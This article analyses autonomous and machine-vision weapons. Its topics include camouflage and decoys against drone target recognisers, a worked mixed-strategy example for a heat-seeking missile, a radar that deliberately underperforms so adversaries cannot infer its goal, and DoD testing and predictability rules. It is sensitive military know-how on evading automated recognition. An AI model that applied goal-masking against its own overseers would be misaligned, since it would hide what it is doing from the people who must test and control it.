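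A person watching the drone's video can easily see a striped truck. UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) describes battlefield drones as still flown by remote human operators in July 2026. The ministry's account of computers taking over in the target area appears to describe longer-range, more automated drones. Neither source gives the proportion of each type. According to CSIS, whose study covers the war up to about the end of 2024, people still decided when to attack.

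If an operator finds the truck and tells the drone to follow it, the stripes give no protection. They may help the drone track the truck, since high-contrast edges are usually easy to follow from one frame to the next. If software searches the video and an operator confirms what it finds, the stripes might prevent an alert, but the operator could still spot the truck unaided. The paint is most useful when the computer searches alone, so Newdick thinks Russia intends it for the search phase, in areas where no Ukrainian is likely to be watching.

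### Ukraine's pictures and updates

Ukraine has a constant supply of combat images, an advantage that the owner of a recogniser in peacetime lacks. CSIS, which interviewed dozens of officials and manufacturers, describes three ways companies get them. They use footage from their own products in combat, collect pictures from social media, or train models on images from the defence ministry's much larger collection. The military picks out the relevant images from that collection and lets the company work with them inside a protected environment, so that the data stays under the military's control.

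Many of these companies train small networks on small collections of images, partly because each network has to run on a cheap computer inside the drone. A small network is also quicker to retrain when Russia changes something. But its training images may include fewer kinds of truck, so it is likely to encounter more things it wasn't trained on. Developers encrypt the software, which makes a captured drone less useful to Russia.

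The only specific update time in the study is for Zvook, a network of microphones that recognises drones and missiles by their noise. When a new type appears, Zvook's team needs about a week to collect enough recordings for training, and then updates every station remotely. That is faster than Moore's six months, but Zvook's task is easier because its stations are fixed and connected to a network, and the new drones keep flying past them, so the team can keep recording them. A vision-guided drone that fails to detect a striped truck, by contrast, may never send back a picture of it.

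According to CSIS, Ukrainian engineers frequently retrain their target recognisers because of decoys and camouflage. Its study says AI can identify decoys and camouflaged equipment that people would miss, but it also lists decoys and camouflage among the most pressing difficulties for automatic recognition. Both could be true if AI recognises some decoys but not others. Some of the favourable judgements probably come from companies that sell the software, and there are no error rates to check them against.

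Even less is public about the response to the stripes. The UT Austin Radionavigation Lab reports that Ukrainian forces confirm they are continuously adapting. But neither Ukraine nor its suppliers appear to have given the date of any model update made in response since June 2026, or said what changed.

### Telling a decoy from a truck

Ukraine's defence ministry says its software distinguishes decoys from real equipment by geometry, surface texture and heat, according to Euromaidan Press. If so, a decoy has more to imitate than Foxer did in 1943, which only had to be noisier than a ship. An inflatable tank with the right outline would also need a convincing surface and a source of heat, which would make it more expensive.

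But checks that catch decoys can make it easier to hide real vehicles. If the software attacks only when geometry, texture and heat all look right, a plywood truck needs a heater as well as good paint, but a real truck escapes if it fails any one test, and stripes might be enough to make it fail. If passing any two tests is enough to trigger an attack, stripes that change only the surface no longer hide a warm truck, but an unheated plywood copy with the right shape and paint will pass. The ministry has not explained how the software combines the three tests, or how often it is wrong.

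The best-documented decoys of the war are designed to fool air defences. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes unarmed Russian drones called Gerbera and Parodiya, which carry a lens that reflects radar strongly enough to make them resemble armed attack drones. It cites media reports that they made up half of the drones in Russian attacks. Each costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs several hundred thousand dollars or more. Ukraine has since fielded the Sting, an interceptor drone that costs $2,500, so a decoy that costs close to $10,000 is now about four times as expensive as the weapon that destroys it. These decoys show that imitation can waste an opponent's money, but they imitate a radar signature, so they are weak evidence about image recognition.

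Maurin fought in Ukraine and now runs a company that develops decoys, so he has a commercial reason to emphasise their value, but he is careful about what he claims to have observed. Near Pokrovsk in January 2025, he made a radio call falsely saying he was in a trench, and Russian soldiers came out to check within two minutes. This was a human reaction, and Maurin calls the effect of deception on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". He suggests that a false signature may work the first time a system encounters it, and that a system trained on confirmed examples will then learn to label it as false, but he says neither is automatic.

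### The missing hit rates

No published figure appears to measure how tyres or stripes changed drones' hit rate. In a CSIS baseline from before the stripes, letting the drone steer itself over the last stretch raised the share of successful attacks from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. An operator had usually already chosen the target in those attacks, so the increase reflects guidance more than recognition and doesn't indicate how well a computer would find a striped truck unaided.

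If drones searching alone hit 75 per cent of plain trucks and 60 per cent of striped ones, records of about 150 attacks on each would usually be enough to suggest that the difference was not chance. The records would have to include drones that flew over a truck without attacking it, because those are the cases in which the paint worked. The comparison would also have to be between trucks on similar roads in similar weather, since Russia may paint the trucks that drive the most dangerous routes.

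Ukraine is better placed than Russia to make this comparison because it receives the drones' video whenever the radio link holds. It also has a good reason to keep the result secret, since Russia could use it to decide whether to keep painting.

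## Can a policy be unpredictable to the enemy and predictable to its owner?

The owner of a weapon can vary how it behaves, much as Russia can keep repainting its trucks so that no recogniser has long to learn one pattern. If the weapon chooses between two behaviours at random, with fixed probabilities, an opponent can't know which one to prepare for. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy, and it can protect a policy even from an opponent who has mapped it completely. But commanders, testers and lawyers need to foresee what a weapon will do, and they have reasons to distrust one that chooses its behaviour at random.

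### A seeker with two modes

Take an invented heat-seeking missile that can either chase the brightest source or reject it. It picks a mode before launch, and the crew of the target aircraft either release a flare or do not. Rejecting the brightest source works badly without a flare, because that source is then the aircraft's own engine. The missile's chances of a hit are:

| Missile's mode | No flare | Flare |
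|---|---|---|
| Chase | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Reject | 0.4 | 0.7 |

If the missile always chases, a crew that knows this will always release a flare, and the missile will hit one time in ten. If it always rejects, the crew will keep their flares, and it will hit four times in ten. The best fixed rule is therefore to always reject, which guarantees a hit probability of only 0.4.

Now let the missile chase with probability p. Its chance of a hit is 0.9p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.5p if there is no flare, and 0.1p + 0.7(1 − p) = 0.7 − 0.6p if there is one. Raising p increases the first number and lowers the second, so the smaller of the two is highest when they are equal:

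0.4 + 0.5p = 0.7 − 0.6p.

This gives p = 3/11 and a hit chance of about 0.54. Even a crew who know both modes, the whole table and the figure of 3/11 can't exploit the policy, because they do no better with a flare than without one. No other policy guarantees a higher hit chance, because the crew can limit any policy to this one by releasing flares 5/11 of the time. Exploitability, the shortfall from perfect play, is 0.14 for always rejecting and zero for the mixture.

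The mixture also makes the hit rate steadier. A missile that always rejects will hit between 40 and 70 per cent of the time, depending on what the crews do, while the mixture hits 54 per cent of the time whatever they do. The owner can therefore predict more precisely how many of the next thousand missiles will hit, even without knowing which mode the next one will use.

This assumes, among other things, that the crew does not learn the mode in time to react. If they did, they would release flares only against chasing missiles, and the hit rate would fall to 0.1 × 3/11 + 0.4 × 8/11, or about 0.32, which is worse than always rejecting. The missile's flight path might reveal the mode, or an opponent might recover the program that generates the missile's random numbers and predict the next ones.

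The guarantee also depends on the table being accurate. Suppose a new flare cuts the chasing missile's chance from 0.1 to 0.05 and the rejecting missile's from 0.7 to 0.5. The old mixture then guarantees only 0.38, while always rejecting still guarantees 0.4. The owner would have to notice the change and lower p to about 0.11 to raise the guarantee to 0.45.

Finally, the two modes must fail in different ways. If some other countermeasure held both modes to 0.2, no mixture of them could guarantee more. Fleets that carry several different networks have the same limitation.

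### Whether training finds the balance

Self-play could in principle find the right mixture without anyone calculating it, since training keeps pushing the policies to change as long as either side can improve. But if each side trains only against the other's latest version, the policies can cycle. The missile chases, so the crew learn to release flares. The missile then learns to reject them, the crew stop using them, and the missile goes back to chasing. Whenever the engineers stop training, they get one of the two fixed rules.

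Training against all of the opponent's past versions works better. If each side always learns the best reply to the other's average behaviour so far, the missile's versions eventually divide into 3/11 that chase and 8/11 that reject. But each version is still a fixed rule, so the owner has to keep the old ones and draw one at random for each launch. Lockheed Martin's dogfighting agent practised against earlier versions of itself, which makes training less likely to cycle through the same strategies but doesn't by itself make the final policy balanced.

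Good poker players have to bluff unpredictably, and training can fall far short of teaching this. The Leduc poker agent that Timbers and colleagues tested was even more exploitable than a random player. In Go, by contrast, both players can see the whole board, so a perfect player never needs to randomise. KataGo lost to the ring attack because it misjudged positions, and choosing at random among moves that all lose the ring would not have saved it.

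Even when a network has learned the right mixture, the missile can fail to follow it because of one line of ordinary code in the surrounding software, the line that selects a mode from the network's probabilities. Suppose the network gives chasing a probability of 0.27 and rejecting 0.73. The guarantee is about 0.54 if the software draws a mode with those probabilities, but it falls to 0.4 if the software takes the likelier mode, because the missile then always rejects.

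Mixed strategies are less useful for a drone's recogniser. A frozen recogniser usually gives the same answer to the same image. A score of 0.73 for "truck" is a measure of confidence, and using it as the probability of acting would make the drone ignore 27 per cent of the objects with that score, which nobody would want. The owner could randomly crop or blur each image before the network processes it, but an opponent can look for a paint pattern that fools the network across all the variations. Changes in angle and light also make the drone's answers vary, but nobody has chosen the probabilities, so this variation doesn't guarantee any protection.

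### Working out what a radar is trying to do

If a system acts to maximise something, an opponent can try to infer what that is and calculate the system's responses from it, rather than mapping them one by one.

Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), in *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?*, study this question for a "cognitive" radar, which adjusts its signals and beams to get the best performance from limited resources. Berry works for Lockheed Martin, which partly funded the research. In their model, a hostile aircraft varies its manoeuvres and measures how the radar reacts to infer the radar's goal. It can then design its jamming around that goal.

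The test for a goal comes from economics, where it shows whether a shopper's purchases fit any consistent set of preferences. In an invented example, a radar divides 12 units of effort between two kinds of measurement. The aircraft's manoeuvres determine how much effort each kind takes, which plays the role of price. When a measurement of the first kind takes 1 unit and one of the second takes 2, the radar makes 8 of the first and 2 of the second. When these requirements are reversed, it makes 2 and 8. Each choice would have taken 18 units under the other's conditions, more than the radar had, so the two choices are consistent.

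Suppose the radar had instead bought 3 and 4.5 units at the first prices, then 4.5 and 3 at the second. At the first prices, the second purchase would have cost 10.5, which was within budget, so choosing the first suggests that the radar prefers it. The same reasoning at the second prices suggests that it prefers the second purchase. No goal under which more measurement is always better can explain both choices.

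With many observations, the opponent writes these comparisons as a set of linear inequalities, which a computer can solve quickly. If they have a solution, the radar behaves as though it had a goal, and the solution provides one:

u(β) = the smallest, over all observations k, of aₖ + bₖ αₖ·(β − βₖ).

Here αₖ is the list of prices in observation k, βₖ is what the radar bought, and the solution supplies the numbers aₖ and bₖ. For the two consistent purchases above, one solution scores any purchase by its cost at the first prices or at the second, whichever is lower. An opponent could use this to predict that the radar will divide its effort evenly when the prices are equal. But other goals usually fit the same data, so the opponent gets a range of possibilities. An opponent who already knows the goal can use a similar test in reverse to learn the radar's resource limits.

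### Hiding the goal

The radar can spoil this test by performing slightly worse than it could. Pattanayak and colleagues calculate responses that make the radar's real goal barely fit the data, while keeping the loss of performance within a limit the owner sets.

In the invented example, suppose the real goal is √x + √y, where x and y are the amounts of the two measurements. The best available purchases are 8 and 2, then 2 and 8, and each scores 4.24. If the radar instead buys 5 and 3.5, then 3.5 and 5, each purchase scores 4.11, a loss of about 3 per cent. The second purchase would then cost 13.5 at the first prices, which is 1.5 over the limit instead of 6. An opponent with slightly inaccurate measurements may no longer be able to tell whether the choices are consistent.

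Pattanayak and colleagues treat this noisy case separately. The opponent runs a statistical test, and the radar chooses its responses to make the opponent more likely to conclude, wrongly, that it is not maximising anything. In simulations of a radar adapting its signals and allocating its beams, a small deliberate loss of performance largely hid the strategy. Other researchers had earlier added random noise to the radar's behaviour, whereas this method calculates which departures from its strategy will most distort the test's result.

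The method assumes that the opponent doesn't know the radar is masking its goal. An opponent who suspected masking could treat a near miss as a warning sign. To use the method against a different kind of inference, the radar would need to know which kind the opponent was using. *How can a Cognitive Radar Mask its Cognition?* (2021) left open how to detect that a radar and its opponent had reached a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone, and the 2022 paper leaves the full game between them to future work. Masking is therefore weaker than the missile's mixture, which works even when the opponent knows about it.

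Knowing the goal of a learned policy is also less useful than knowing the goal of this radar, which calculates the response that best serves its goal. Everybody knew that KataGo's goal was to win at Go, but that didn't reveal its trouble with rings. Inferring a system's goal helps an opponent predict what it does well, but not the failures that training left behind, and hiding the goal doesn't remove those failures.

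### What commanders, testers and lawyers need to foresee

The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons requires enough testing to be confident that a weapon will "function as anticipated" against adaptive enemies using realistic countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask an operator. Relevant staff must be able to audit and explain its technology and data sources. Testers must look for unanticipated emergent behaviour, and commanders and operators must understand the system's limits, including under enemy action. Lawyers must check that the weapon is consistent with the law of war.

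The directive does not require a weapon to do the same thing every time. The two-mode missile hits 54 per cent of the time whatever the enemy does, so it arguably functions as anticipated better than a missile whose hit rate could be anywhere from 40 to 70 per cent. Its behaviour is also easy to explain, because an engineer can say which mode it picked and why it picks at random. A learned policy that always responds the same way, for reasons nobody can explain, may have more trouble meeting the directive.

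Arthur Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), written for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, separates two meanings of predictability. A system is technically predictable if it performs in use as it did in testing. It is operationally predictable if people can anticipate its individual actions. No autonomous system is completely predictable in this second sense, because it will encounter situations its operators did not foresee. The study treats understanding how a system works as a further requirement. The two-mode missile is technically predictable, at least while the table remains valid, but its designers deliberately gave up some operational predictability.

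The directive's requirements described here date from January 2023 and may have changed. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Gallego (2026), a letter from a Democratic senator to the defense secretary, asked how the department would reduce the risks of any revision that shortened testing or limited human judgement. Michael Horowitz, the former official responsible for the previous update, told NOTUS he was less worried because he trusts the military to prioritise reliability.

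A department official also told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop. That doesn't fit the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, which needs no operator once activated. With such a weapon, the last human judgement may come before launch, so the person making it has to foresee what the weapon might do later.

Congress may put some of these requirements into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a committee draft from June that would write the review process into law and require fail-safes and human supervision. It would also require weapons to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets, and create a central store of reports on failures and near misses. DOT&E would have to check that weapons function as anticipated against adaptive adversaries, but the Pentagon's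 budget request would cut DOT&E's funding by two-thirds.

Some key terms remain unclear. Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed the directive's additional design constraints but objected to its waivers and ambiguous terms. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds that people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

### Testing a weapon that tosses a coin

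Randomness means testing requires more trials, but the increase is limited if the weapon has only a few modes. If each of two modes takes 300 trials, a tester who can set the missile's mode needs 600. A tester who can't set it needs about 1,100 launches to see 300 chases, so the owner should build in a switch that sets the mode for testing.

Each mode has to be acceptable by itself, so a lawyer can't simply approve the average. Suppose a missile hits something it should not in 2 per cent of launches when it chases and in 0.5 per cent when it rejects. If it chases in three launches out of eleven, the average is about 0.9 per cent, but those three launches still carry the full 2 per cent risk. The missile should therefore choose at random only between acceptable modes.

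The owner may even be able to know the draw in advance. Frequency-hopping radios change channel in an order that looks random to a jammer, but the sender and receiver both calculate it from a secret key. A missile could choose its mode the same way, and a commander with a copy of the key could work out the mode before launch. Each missile would need its own key, or the enemy could use the key from one captured missile to predict the rest. Commanders would also have to accept the draws they got, because if they kept setting aside missiles in chase mode, the enemy would face a different mixture and might notice.

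The key would also help after an accident, because investigators could use it to reproduce the draw and distinguish its effect from that of a fault in the network. The records the Senate draft calls for would serve the same purpose.

### Hand-written limits around a learned policy

Owners can make a learned policy more predictable by enclosing it in hand-coded limits. The network controls searching and manoeuvring, while ordinary software stops the system from leaving an area, flying too low or attacking after a certain time. The directive's requirement about time and area comes close to requiring such limits. Testers can check the limits without understanding the network. For example, the software can turn a drone back at the edge of a circle 10 kilometres in radius whatever the network outputs, as long as the drone's estimate of its position is correct.

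But these limits are simple rules that an opponent can exploit, like those in older weapons. An opponent who watches where drones turn back can estimate the edge of the circle and park trucks just beyond it. The opponent still learns much less than the Allies did from the T5's steering rule, because the edge shows only where the drone won't attack, not how to deceive it inside the circle.

Limits that depend on the target can give the opponent more ways to interfere. If a weapon breaks off whenever its sensors disagree, an opponent can protect a truck just by making them disagree, without having to make the weapon mistake the truck for something else. If the weapon refers the decision to an operator instead, it needs a working radio link. Owners may accept this weakness because an opponent who triggers the limit causes a missed attack, while a weapon without the limit might strike the wrong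 target. But a weapon that breaks off too readily is useless, and the directive states that reducing failures does not mean never engaging targets.

The filter on the X-62A shows a similar trade-off in manoeuvre. An opponent who knew the minimum height could try to draw the aircraft down to it, where the filter would take over and make the aircraft's next move easier to predict. The published flight tests checked whether the filter kept the aircraft safe, not whether an enemy could exploit it.

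Owners can make limits harder to exploit by changing them between missions, which removes two of the old conditions for exploitation, identical copies and slow change. They can also randomise behaviour within a limit. A drone that must never go beyond 10 kilometres could turn back at a random distance between 8 and 10. It would never break the limit, and on average it would cover about 81 per cent of the permitted area. An opponent who parked a truck 9 kilometres out couldn't be sure whether the next drone would reach it.

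### How much randomness to accept

Eckersley (2018) put predictability first in *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage*, a paper for the Electronic Frontier Foundation. He called reinforcement-learning systems particularly unpredictable and advised militaries to keep machine learning away from target selection and fire control. He also described these systems as unsuited to complex deployment, which is partly out of date because agents trained this way have since flown real fighters. He worried more that interactions between opposing countries' automated systems may be impossible to model and could start or escalate a conflict by accident. Deliberate randomness would make that modelling harder. If two systems each make ten random choices between two options, their encounter can unfold in 2²⁰ ways, or about a million.

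Simmons-Edler and colleagues also worry about escalation. They describe a system patrolling a tense border that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. In that situation, the owner wants the other side to predict the weapon's response so that nobody provokes it by mistake. They also consider predictability an advantage of older weapons such as the Harpy, though the predictability of the T5 and the spin-scan missile helped opponents too.

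An enemy may also want an accident to happen. Senator Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed attempts to undermine American basing and overflight rights by causing or exploiting incidents with autonomous weapons, according to his office. Good average performance offers little protection against this, because one bad incident might be enough to damage those rights.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) says he thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them, but not in close ground combat, where the decision needs human judgement. Ramos led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, and in 2009 he authorised fire on the wrong position, wounding two Rangers, although every report he had pointed the same way. His example shows that people with good information can make the kind of mistake that predictability rules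 aim to prevent.

Researchers who work on deception are more willing to let a system depart from its most predictable behaviour, as long as the departure is bounded. Pattanayak and colleagues' radar loses some accuracy by picking slightly worse signals, but its owner can cap the loss in advance. The owner in Fenaux and colleagues' game could publish the odds of using each model. Neither team had to consider a weapon that might kill the wrong person.

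The two positions conflict less if the owner separates the decision to attack from the way the weapon carries it out. Rules about what the weapon may attack, where and when can stay fixed and open to inspection, while the weapon varies its route, search pattern or seeker mode among options that both testers and lawyers have approved. This is harder when the manner of attack changes the danger to bystanders, as with the missile whose chase mode hit the wrong thing four times as often. If the owner removed that mode, only the missile's fixed rule would remain, and a crew who knew the rule could hold the hit rate to 40 per cent by not releasing their flares.
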